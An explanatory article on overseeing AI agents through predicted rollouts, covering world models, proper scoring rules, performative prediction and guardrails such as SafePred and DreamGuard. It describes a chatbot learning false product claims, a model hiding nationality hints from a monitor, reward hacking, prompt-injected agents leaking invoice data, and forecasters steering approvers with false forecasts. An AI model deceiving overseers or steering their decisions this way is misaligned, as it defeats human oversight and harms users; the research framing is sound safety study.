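# Overseeing AI agents through their predicted rollouts when predictions can shape outcomes

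## What it means to approve a plan by its predicted rollout

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as searching, writing and running code, sending messages and changing records. A plan is the course of action that the agent proposes. Organisations that do not want an agent to act entirely on its own give a person, the approver, the power to accept or reject its plans. One possible basis for this decision is the predicted rollout, a step-by-step forecast of the actions the agent will take under the plan and the states of the world that will follow. The approver reads this forecast before the agent starts to carry out the plan.

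In common practice, users mostly approve or correct single actions and have to imagine the later consequences, as He and Lim observe in *From Control to Foresight* (2026). In their example, an agent planning a trip through several cities proposes a cheap connection with a one-hour layover, and the traveller, who sees no alternative, approves it. A preview of several possible futures would have shown that the connection had a 30% risk of delay and that a later flight without that risk cost $50 more.

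Forecasts matter more when nobody can undo the action. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent locked in a room. The agent can try to break a reinforced door or crawl into an air vent. It first tries both options in a world model, finds that the door will hold and that the vent leads out, and only then moves.

### The loop behind a rollout

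A rollout needs a world model: a learned or hand-built model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The state is a description of whatever matters to the task, such as which computer system is running, how much work is waiting and who is on duty. With W for the world model, s for a state, a for an action and a hat for anything predicted, one step of the forecast is

ŝₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ)

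which is, in slightly different notation, how Qian and colleagues write it. The real world stays as it was. To get a rollout, the system feeds the predicted state back in, together with the plan's next action, and repeats this until it reaches a horizon of L steps, where the forecast stops. The result is a sequence s₀, a₀, ŝ₁, a₁, ŝ₂ and so on up to the last predicted state, and this sequence, put into words or charts, goes to the approver. From the second step on, every prediction rests on an earlier prediction. He and Lim accordingly treat depth as a trade-off: a longer forecast shows more of what follows, and its uncertainty compounds.

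When a plan specifies every action, the rollout only has to predict what happens in the world. Most plans leave some decisions open ("if the copy fails, find out why and try again"), so the rollout must also predict what the agent will decide. Because more than one next state is usually possible, a system may run the rollout many times with different random draws. If an outage occurs in 200 of 1,000 runs, the approver sees "20% chance of an outage".

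Suppose a company has to replace the system that handles its customers' payments, and its agent proposes two ways of doing so. Under the weekend switch, the agent closes the old system on a Saturday night and opens the new one on Sunday. Under the gradual migration, the two systems run side by side for three months while the agent moves customers across in batches, which costs a good deal more. A manager who cannot check the code herself reads a rollout of each plan and approves one. The rollout of the weekend switch might look like this, in shortened form:

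| Current state | Proposed action | Predicted next state |
|---|---|---|
| The old system takes all payments | Close it at 10 p.m. on Saturday | No payments; 1,400 unfinished transactions in a queue |
| No payments; 1,400 transactions in the queue | Copy all customer records to the new system | Copy complete by 9 a.m. on Sunday; 300 records fail a check |
| 300 faulty records; queue still waiting | Repair the records, clear the queue, open the new system | All payments on the new system; 20% chance of an outage of over an hour within six months |

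The rollout of the gradual migration ends with a 5% chance of such an outage. The manager has to decide whether the lower risk is worth three months of paying for two systems. If the predicted risk for either plan is wrong, she may choose the worse one.

The source of the figures matters. The agent can forecast its own plan, which takes few resources, and the system that will choose the actions is in some ways well placed to predict them. He and Lim call this option tempting but uncertain, because language models that simulate their own futures may invent details, leave out dependencies or produce overly optimistic trajectories. The same system would also supply both the proposal and the evidence for it.

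A separate model can do the forecasting instead. For a set of questions about pictures, Qian and colleagues had the agent describe a change in words, and Wan2.1, a video-generating model, produced a picture of the result. Developers then don't have to train the same system both to propose plans and to predict how they will go, but the separation doesn't determine what they train the forecaster to do.

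A simulator can also run the plan. For their games and robot tasks, Qian and colleagues, who use "simulator" and "world model" as synonyms, copied the environment in its current state and carried out the action in the copy, so the predicted state was accurate. This works where the environment has well-defined rules, and He and Lim give games and code execution as examples. The company could rehearse copying its records on a test system and would probably learn to the minute how long it takes. It could not copy its customers, its bank or its own night shift, so any forecast about them has to come from a model of how people behave.

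### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome can't prove a 20% forecast of an outage right or wrong, because even if the forecast is correct, the outage should happen one time in five. Anyone who wants to train, pay or compare forecasters therefore needs a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a probability forecast according to what happened.

Meteorologists had argued about such formulas for half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described what a bad one does. Forecasters start "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. Brier's remedy was to take the squared distance between the forecast and the event. For a single yes-or-no event, with f for the forecast probability and y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score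 is

S(f, y) = −(f − y)²

so that 0 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds up both categories, rain and no rain, and runs from 0 to 2 with low scores best.) The other standard formula is the logarithmic score: ln f if the event happens, ln(1 − f) if it does not. It punishes misplaced confidence much harder. A forecaster who gives an outage a 1% chance and then sees one scores −0.98 under Brier's rule and −4.6 under the logarithmic rule, and a forecast of zero would have cost an infinite amount.

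The logarithmic score is the negative of the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

Both formulas are strictly proper. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, this means that a forecaster who believes in a probability q gets the highest expected score by reporting q, and a lower one by reporting anything else. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. The event happens with probability q and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, so

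expected score = −q(1 − f)² − (1 − q)f²

= −(f − q)² − q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only f. The first term is zero when f equals q and negative otherwise, and the second term does not contain f, so the honest report, f = q, maximizes the expected score. The logarithmic score has expected value q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f), and setting its derivative with respect to f to zero also gives f = q. In the payment example, a forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance of an outage and reports 20% expects a Brier score of −0.16. Reporting a reassuring 5% lowers the expected score to about −0.18.

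Many sensible-looking payment formulas don't make honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability f of an outage and is paid f if it happens and 1 − f if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% then does best by reporting zero. Gneiting and Raftery warn against a similar linear score, also intuitively appealing, for forecasts of continuous quantities.

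The two-line proof keeps q fixed while f varies. In an early paper on the theory, McCarthy (1956) likewise assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote the passage in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and observe that most later work on scoring rules has kept the assumption. It is harmless for forecasts of rain, but it fails when a manager reads a forecast to decide what her company will do.

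### How a forecast gets into the outcome

A performative forecast changes the probability of what it forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give two examples. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, so drivers choose that road and fill it.

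According to *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, an article on the ethics of prediction, a prediction can shape outcomes only after somebody treats it as credible and then uses it. People may find it credible because of the forecaster's reputation, because others already rely on it, or just because the procedure they work under calls for a prediction at that point. Approval by rollout is such a procedure, and its purpose is to have somebody act on the forecast.

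First, the forecasts in the payment example can change which plan goes ahead. If the predicted risk of an outage is 20% for the weekend switch and 5% for the gradual migration, the manager may well pay for the gradual migration. If the weekend figure had been 6%, she would probably have saved the money. Both figures are conditional forecasts, meaning they predict what would happen if the company carried out a given plan, and only the forecast for the plan she chooses can be checked. If she chooses the gradual migration, nobody learns how the weekend switch would have gone, so the forecast that led her to reject it is never tested. This limits what any scoring rule can achieve when the forecasts also determine which plan is chosen.

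A forecast can also change how people behave after approval. An operations team that expects an outage puts ten engineers on the Sunday shift and catches the fault within minutes, so the outage never happens. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. If customers hear that the company expects to lose business during the change, some will leave because of it. Tying the forecast to a particular plan does not remove this effect, since the engineers and customers react after the manager has chosen the plan.

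Sometimes a prediction changes only how the outcome is measured. Engineers who have read that the migration will go smoothly may log a long failure as planned maintenance. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* distinguishes this from a real change in the outcome and illustrates it with predictive policing. Software marks a district as a likely centre of crime, the police send extra patrols there, and the patrols record more offences. The statistics then match the prediction even if the number of offences committed is the same as before.

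Such records then become training data, so a forecast can shape later forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in practice a deployed model changes people's behaviour, and therefore the data used to train the next version, although standard machine learning assumes that the process generating the data does not depend on the model. If the company's managers keep rejecting weekend switches because the rollouts look bad, its logs will increasingly consist of gradual migrations. Those logs will contain less and less evidence about weekend switches, so if the original forecasts were too pessimistic, retraining the world model on the new data will not correct them. Whether the model stabilises under repeated retraining, and what it then predicts, depends on how strongly its predictions affect the world.

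### Error, influence and steering

A rollout can mislead the manager even when it has no performative effect. For example, the world model's training data may not include a switch on a holiday weekend, when the bank settles accounts on a different schedule, so the model puts the risk at 5% when it is really 20%. This is an innocent error, because the figure would be just as wrong if no one had seen it. Better data or a test against past projects might expose it.

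A forecast can also influence the outcome unintentionally. Suppose the forecaster gives a risk of 20%, which is correct if the company carries on as usual. The manager is alarmed and doubles the staff on duty, and the risk falls to 8%. The forecast changed the outcome and became inaccurate as a result, but the forecaster did not consider its effect on staffing when arriving at 20%.

In the remaining case, the system outputs a forecast partly because of the effect that forecast will have. The second term of the Brier calculation, −q(1 − q), matters here. It lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.16 when the risk is 20% but by only about 0.05 when the risk is 5%, because likely outcomes are easier to predict than uncertain ones. The forecaster can't reduce this loss unless f can change q. If it can, a forecast that makes the more predictable outcome more likely may score better than an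 honest one. For example, a forecaster scored only on the plan the company adopts could report a 60% risk for the weekend switch and so steer the manager towards the migration.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows through theory and numerical experiments that proper scoring rules can give experts an incentive to manipulate the world through their predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute a model's success partly to learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and partly to steering, which means moving the world to where the model fits better. Neither result requires malice or anything like human intention. A training process that reinforces whatever scores well could produce steering that nobody asked for, though whether real training does so is an empirical question.

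People deliberately use predictions to shape outcomes. In *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, a RAND Corporation paper, Rochberg (1967) allowed for a predictor who has little faith in the prediction and cares mainly about its effects. He also asked whether a national leader could carry out a policy simply by making the right prediction at the right time.

All of these can produce the same page, so an approver may not be able to tell them apart by reading it. A "20% chance of an outage" could be a mistake, an honest estimate that will set off a reaction, or a number that training favoured because of the decision it leads to. After six months without an outage, the manager still would not know which it had been.

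### From bank runs to oracles

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast invalidates itself, because people act on it. The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Merton (1948), who used it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* for a false belief that becomes true through the behaviour it provokes. His example was an invented bank that was sound until a rumour of insolvency led its depositors to withdraw their money, which ruined it. In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy" that prevents what it predicts. He remarked that predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not influence its orbit. Others kept rediscovering the idea under new names, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among them.

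In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani answered the pessimists in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished a private prediction, which nobody hears, from a public one, which people react to. They proved that if a correct private prediction is possible, a correct public one exists too, as long as the outcome stays within bounds and responds to the prediction without sudden jumps. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about election polls, which may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. But these proofs show only that a correct public prediction exists. To find it, Palacio-Vera notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), the forecaster would have to know the whole system, including how far people will believe the forecast.

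The problem reached AI safety through the proposal for an oracle AI, a system that answers questions or makes predictions and takes no other action. Armstrong and co-authors discussed the design in 2012 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. It was attractive because a machine that only answers might be safer than one that pursues its own goals. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explain why the restriction may not be enough. If a widely trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices rise. If it predicts a fall, they sell and prices fall. Either prediction would be accurate, so something about the oracle other than its accuracy will determine which one it gives. A manager reviewing two rollouts is in much the same position as the oracle's customers, except that the forecasts describe what an agent will do as soon as she approves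 a plan.

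## The case for judging plans by their predicted consequences

Usually, a person approves an AI agent's actions one at a time. Supporters of approval by rollout start by pointing out that this person often can't see what makes an action harmful by looking at the action alone.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. In an experiment with 80 people, those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, while those who saw the combined consequence spelled out next to the original instruction and the supporting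 events approved 24%. The stated consequences came from a record of what the agent had already done, so the experiment supports showing people consequences but did not test forecasts.

In other cases the harm comes later. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to get a project's code running. The upgrade looks harmless, but it breaks package managers and critical services that depended on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the whole system. A user who doesn't know about those dependencies won't discover them by studying the request more carefully, but a forecast that ran a few steps further could reveal them.

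*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that almost all of them were dissatisfied with one task and attributed this to the agent sending an email without showing it to them first. It recommends that agents show a preview and ask for confirmation before any irreversible or externally visible action. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) similarly argues that agents should do most of their practice in a world model, because an agent still learning on a live account could move real money. Yang focuses mainly on training and testing, but the argument also applies to approving plans, since a bad outcome does no damage while it is only a prediction.

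### Showing the approver several futures

He and Lim respond to these complaints by proposing a way for people and agents to work together, which they call simulation-in-the-loop. They point out that an agent may search a whole tree of possible actions before it proposes anything, while the user sees only one path through that tree. They want the agent to show several branches, each with its main risks and trade-offs, before anyone commits to one.

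In their flight example, the traveller would see both the later, safer flight and one into a different airport, which she had not thought of. Until then she may not have known whether she minded landing somewhere else. He and Lim expect people to discover many of their requirements by exploring simulated futures. In the payment example, a manager who believed she cared mostly about cost might read that 1,400 transactions would sit in a queue overnight and realise that she won't accept that at any price. An ordinary planning program can't help her discover this requirement, because it looks for the best path to a goal already specified.

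He and Lim describe three choices that the designer of such a preview must make. One is depth, which is how far ahead the forecast runs. If the forecast for the weekend switch stopped on Sunday evening, the switch would look like a success, because the predicted outages occur over the following six months. A deeper forecast would include them, but it would also be more uncertain and give the manager more to read.

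Breadth is the number of futures shown. A single future is easy to take in but encourages the reader to overlook alternatives, and a large number overwhelms the reader. The number of possible futures also grows quickly. Three options at each of five decisions make 243 paths, so a person or a program has to select a few. According to He and Lim, the selected futures should differ in ways that matter to the decision. If the manager saw only four weekend switches, each on a different Saturday, she would not learn that a gradual migration was possible. Whoever selects the futures can therefore influence her decision considerably, even if every forecast she sees is accurate.

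Granularity is the amount of detail in a predicted rollout. Running the migration code on a test system gives rich information but takes time. A language model can sketch the same events much faster but less reliably. In He and Lim's proposal, the stakes of the task determine how to trade speed against detail and reliability.

All of this comes from a perspective paper by He and Lim, which makes a proposal and contains no user study. They list cognitive load as an unsolved problem and accept that a preview only adds noise if users can't work it into their decisions. The figures in the flight example are illustrative.

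### Filters that act on predicted consequences

Developers have built working systems around the same idea. Most are guardrails, software that checks each action an agent proposes and can block it. Many guardrails judge only the action itself, while a newer group first predicts its consequences.

SafePred, which Chen and colleagues built for agents that operate a computer, uses a large language model as its world model. Before each action, the model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the current plan, the most recent steps and a set of safety rules. It predicts in ordinary language what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the task in the longer run, such as whether it will create an obstacle that the agent can't undo. The same model then lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into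 a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. SafePred does not produce a multi-step rollout, because Chen and colleagues consider long chains of predicted screens unreliable, especially where an attacker can interfere partway through.

The SafePred tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. OS-Harm consists of tasks in desktop programs, where the danger comes from planted instructions or the agent's own bad decisions. WASP plants malicious instructions in GitHub and Reddit pages. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competing method on WASP, checks actions against written rules and gives the agent feedback, but makes no forecast. The figures are percentages of tasks.

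| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: followed the rules and finished | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: followed the rules and finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 15.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 23.0 | 92.9 | 67.9 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 34.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |

On OS-Harm, a general safety prompt made the agent follow the rules more often but finish fewer tasks, whereas SafePred improved both. SafePred beat HarmonyGuard by only about five or six points in following the rules. It had a larger lead in finished tasks, but some of that probably comes from the revised plans rather than the forecasts. A language model, not a person, judged whether the agent had followed the rules.

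SafePred is also slow. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured more than seven seconds per check, compared with about 25 milliseconds for their own guardrail, *DreamGuard*. DreamGuard replaces the large language model with a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the agent's work as a fixed-length list of numbers. Given a proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and uses it to estimate whether the action would do immediate harm and whether the sequence as a whole is heading towards harm. A sequence can be harmful even when each step looks routine, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to that folder. DreamGuard combines the two estimates to pass, hold or block the action.

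Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over many steps. On SafetyDrift runs held out of training, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of the unsafe ones, on average 3.6 steps before the first harmful action, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. On three other benchmarks, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones. The best evidence that prediction itself helps comes from a variant that scored the current state instead of the predicted next one. On one benchmark, this variant caught almost as many unsafe runs as DreamGuard, but its false alarm rate was 25.4%, compared with 9.8% for DreamGuard.

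When Lin and colleagues ran SafePred on their four benchmarks, it caught only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs. The table above counts how often an agent behaved well after receiving guidance, rather than how often the guardrail raised an alarm, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the gap is wide enough that a developer shouldn't expect a filter's results on one set of tasks to carry over to another.

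FOREWARN, a robot system presented in *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), is closer to approval by rollout because it compares whole plans and puts their predicted outcomes into words. Wu and colleagues began with a robot arm that had learned several ways of doing a task from demonstrations but often chose a bad one. The arm's controller generates 100 short motion plans, and FOREWARN reduces them to six distinct ones. A world model predicts the next 64 steps of each plan as a series of hidden states. A vision-language model trained to interpret those states describes each outcome in words, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". It then compares the descriptions with the user's instructions and picks a plan.

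In 20 trials per task, FOREWARN raised the success rate from 30% to 80% for picking up a cup, from 20% to 70% for a bag of chips and from 10% to 70% for moving a fork into a bowl. A version without the world model reached 40%, 20% and 20%. The written descriptions helped when the researchers changed the instructions. After they added that the cup's handle had oil on it, FOREWARN still succeeded in 80% of trials, while a simple classifier that read the same hidden states and sorted plans into successes and failures fell from 80% to zero.

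The descriptions also introduced most of the errors. They matched what happened 87% of the time for the cup and 75% for the bag. When Wu and colleagues replaced the predicted future with the true one, these figures rose only to 92% and 77%. Even a nearly perfect forecast can therefore mislead if it is described inaccurately.

In all three systems, a model or a program reads the forecast, rather than a person. These systems are good evidence that predictions contain information that helps catch bad actions, but much weaker evidence that a manager would decide better after reading a rollout. Software can check every action without tiring, and DreamGuard's forecast is a list of numbers that no person could read. A filter also applies rules or instructions that somebody has already written, so it can't help people discover what they want, which is a large part of what He and Lim hope for. None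 of the three teams trained an agent against its filter, so it is still unknown whether an agent rewarded for getting past the filter would learn to choose harmful actions whose forecasts look harmless.

### Training on judgements of imagined behaviour

Before language-model agents existed, researchers were already asking people to judge imagined behaviour so that agents could be trained safely. An agent that learns by trial and error has to do something unsafe, such as driving off a cliff, to learn to avoid it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* so that an agent could learn from imagined behaviour instead. ReQueST first learns a world model from recorded behaviour and uses it to generate imagined trajectories. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to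 predict the labels. Together, the networks form a reward model, which scores behaviour as the user would. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied, and only then does the agent act in the real environment, using both models to choose its actions.

The user's time is limited, so ReQueST looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a label would be, p is the probability of the trajectory under the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. They pick out trajectories on which the networks disagree, trajectories with the highest predicted reward, trajectories with the lowest, and trajectories unlike any that the user has labelled. The high-reward queries serve as a safety check. If the reward model gives top marks to something bad, the user sees it and can correct it before the agent does it.

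In a simple navigation task with a trap, the resulting agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels for real behaviour failed 75% of the time, because they had rarely been near the trap during training. The users were simulated by programs that always gave the correct label.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the exercise with paid contractors and a three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples near a cliff edge. The contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world to provide data for the world model, and 10 hours rating imagined video clips. The agent collected two of the three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning. People can evidently judge imagined behaviour well enough for an agent to learn from their ratings. But the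 contractors only had to judge whether the agent was getting closer to an apple or to the edge, in clips covering less than a second of movement, whereas the manager has to judge six months of a company's operations.

ReQueST also depends less on accurate forecasts than approval does. In the navigation task, it worked best with λ at zero, when the imagined trajectories didn't have to be physically possible. The reward model can still learn what the user dislikes from a label on an impossible event, whereas an approver who relies on an impossible forecast makes a mistake.

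### Whose foresight supplies the reward

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which raters usually give right after reading an answer. Raters therefore have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the answer itself can influence their guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Satisfaction rose during training while customers got less and less of what they needed.

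Their remedy is to simulate the purchase and its outcome, and show both to the rater before asking for a rating. They argue that this works even if the simulation comes from the AI's own world model and contains errors, provided that the chatbot's answer can't affect the simulated facts. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. A false claim about the television's resolution then won't raise the rating, because the simulated television still won't have that resolution.

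A language model replaced human raters during training, but Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, 64% regretted their purchase, compared with 23% of those who used the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes. Before they learned the outcome, the two groups were almost equally satisfied, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. This is probably the strongest experimental support for judging by predicted consequences.

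Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend nearly the opposite. They worry about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want, and particularly about schemes that take several steps and that no overseer would recognise. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such schemes because it trains the agent to choose each action so as to maximise

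rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. An early action that does nothing useful pays off if it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains the agent to maximise only

rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is the overseer's own estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only when the overseer expects each step to help. In making the estimate, the overseer must not use the observed results of the action.

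In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the rewritten versions. The researchers had built the data so that nationality revealed the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, but under MONA it did not. The researchers then replaced the overseer's estimate with something close to a rollout. A second, frozen model continued from each rewritten application to a loan decision, and the score of that decision became the approval. The hidden hints returned because the frozen model also responded to tone.

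In MONA, the overseer therefore predicts a plan's consequences without relying on the agent's forecast, so the agent gains nothing from a plan whose advantages only it can foresee. But an agent trained this way would be unlikely to find a move like one the Go program AlphaGo played, which experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems. They also acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA allows the agent to explain its reasons before the rating, but this can make such deception more likely. A predicted rollout written by the agent would be an explanation of this kind.

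The two sets of results are compatible. In the shopping study, the simulated outcome included what the customer cared about, and the chatbot's words could not change it. In the loan experiment, the score counted correct decisions but not how the model reached them, so the model learned to exploit the part that nobody was scoring. Similarly, if the payment company's rollouts report outages but not lost transactions, and approvals feed back into training, the agent may learn to avoid outages by dropping payments.

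### What the view takes for granted

Approval by rollout can protect the manager only if three things are true:

1. The forecast is accurate. This applies to the plans she rejects as well as the one she approves, because she compares them. World models make measurable errors.
2. Nothing has shaped the forecast to win her approval. Liang and colleagues' argument fails if the same ratings also train the world model, because a rosier simulation would then earn a higher rating. Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, tries to meet this condition with a forecaster that has no goals of its own.
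3. She can read the forecast and understand what it implies. In a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman proposed that AI systems should ask before any consequential action and that pressing "Okay" should not be enough. The person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits, and the AI might have to teach the background and even set a quiz. Schulman expected heavy pressure to drop such a rule, because it slows everything down.

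Efforts to meet one condition can undermine another. A shorter and simpler rollout is easier to read but may leave out the step that matters. Training the forecaster on the manager's ratings is the obvious way to make its forecasts clearer, but it would also teach the forecaster which forecasts she tends to approve.

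## Why a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may steer the choice of plan

A developer who doesn't want a forecaster to learn what the manager likes to approve can reward it for accuracy instead. When the forecaster predicts rain, a strictly proper scoring rule gives it the highest expected score for reporting what it believes. The rule may not reward honesty when the forecaster predicts the outcomes of several plans, because the company carries out only one of them.

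### The rejected plan never gets a score

Suppose the payment company's job is now harder, and success means moving every customer by the end of the quarter without a long outage. The gradual migration has a 50% chance of success and the weekend switch has a 25% chance. The forecaster has correctly calculated both probabilities. The manager relies only on the forecasts and approves the plan with the higher forecast chance of success. The forecaster is scored only on its forecast for that plan.

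The probabilities come from an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who in 2010 published the first formal analysis of decisions made this way. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, works through it with the logarithmic score. Three possible pairs of forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast for the gradual migration | Forecast for the weekend switch | Plan approved | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
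|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | Gradual migration | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | Weekend switch | −0.19 | −0.56 |
| 50% (true) | 51% (false) | Weekend switch | −0.26 | −0.70 |

The false forecast in the middle row halves the company's chance of success and raises the forecaster's reward under both rules. The forecaster isn't penalised for the false 20%, because the gradual migration never happens and nobody scores that figure. In the bottom row, the forecaster brings about the same decision by overstating the weekend switch's chance of success. Because that plan goes ahead, the scoring rule penalises the false figure and the advantage disappears.

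An audit would not catch the false forecast in the middle row. The company would see that about a quarter of the approved plans with a forecast of 25% succeeded, and would conclude that the forecaster was well calibrated. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the forecast is observationally correct, because it is right about whatever the company might do after reading it, but not counterfactually correct, because it is wrong about the options the company ruled out because of it.

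### Predictable plans score better

The forecaster scores higher on the weekend switch because its result is easier to predict. If a plan succeeds with probability q, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of −q(1 − q). This score is lowest, at −0.25, when q = 0.5, and rises to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. The forecaster therefore expects the same score, −0.09, from a plan with a 10% chance of success as from one with a 90% chance. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest at q = 0.5 and rises to zero toward either extreme.

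Choosing a different formula of this kind doesn't help. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of q, meaning its curve bends upwards everywhere. If the rule also treats success and failure alike, the curve is symmetrical around 0.5, so its lowest point is there. The property that rewards honesty about a single event therefore also gives the forecaster a lower expected score on uncertain plans.

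How much harm this does depends on the plans. If one plan has a 90% chance of success and the other 70%, the better plan is also the more predictable one, so the forecaster gains nothing by misleading the manager. If both chances are below 50%, the incentive always favours the worse plan. It also favours the worse plan when the chances are 70% and 10%, because the forecaster scores −0.21 on average if the manager picks the first plan and −0.09 if the manager picks the second. Even when the incentive favours the safer plan, as in the original payment example, the company may pay for safety that the manager would not have chosen.

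A related problem appears when several forecasters revise one another's work. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, each forecaster earns the new forecast's score minus the score of the forecast it replaces, and the organiser cancels payments for actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one-third.

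If the expert corrects only the solar figure, the company picks wind and pays nothing, because the expert has not improved the wind figure. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9. The expert can be paid for knowing that solar is a poor investment only if the company invests in solar. A developer who rewarded a second model for improving on a first model's rollouts would create the same incentive.

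Othman and Sandholm proved that no cleverer formula avoids the problem under three conditions, which Hudson restates:

1. There is one forecaster.
2. The scoring rule is symmetric, so relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. Brier and logarithmic scores depend on the probability given to whatever happened, not on whether it was good.
3. The decision-maker always takes the action that looks best according to the forecasts.

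Under these conditions, no scoring rule guarantees both that the decision-maker chooses the action she would prefer if she knew the truth and that she gets a correct forecast for it. Some proposed remedies give up one of the conditions by randomising the choice or making forecasters compete.

Symmetry looks like the easiest condition to drop. The manager could add a bonus of 1 whenever the approved plan succeeds, which changes the expected reward for an honest forecast from −q(1 − q) to

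q − q(1 − q) = q².

This rises steadily with q. The gradual migration now earns the forecaster 0.25 and the weekend switch about 0.06, so the forecaster no longer gains from the false forecast. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward to train language models that answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. The paper proves that the reward favours giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating confidence honestly.

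The proof requires a scoring rule with a bounded penalty. Under the logarithmic score, a plan with a 1% chance of success would still earn more than one with a 50% chance, even with the bonus (about −0.05 against −0.19). Even the Brier score, whose penalty is bounded, must stay small relative to the bonus. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the Brier score's weight rises above 1, plans that are sufficiently certain to fail again earn more than some plans whose success is doubtful.

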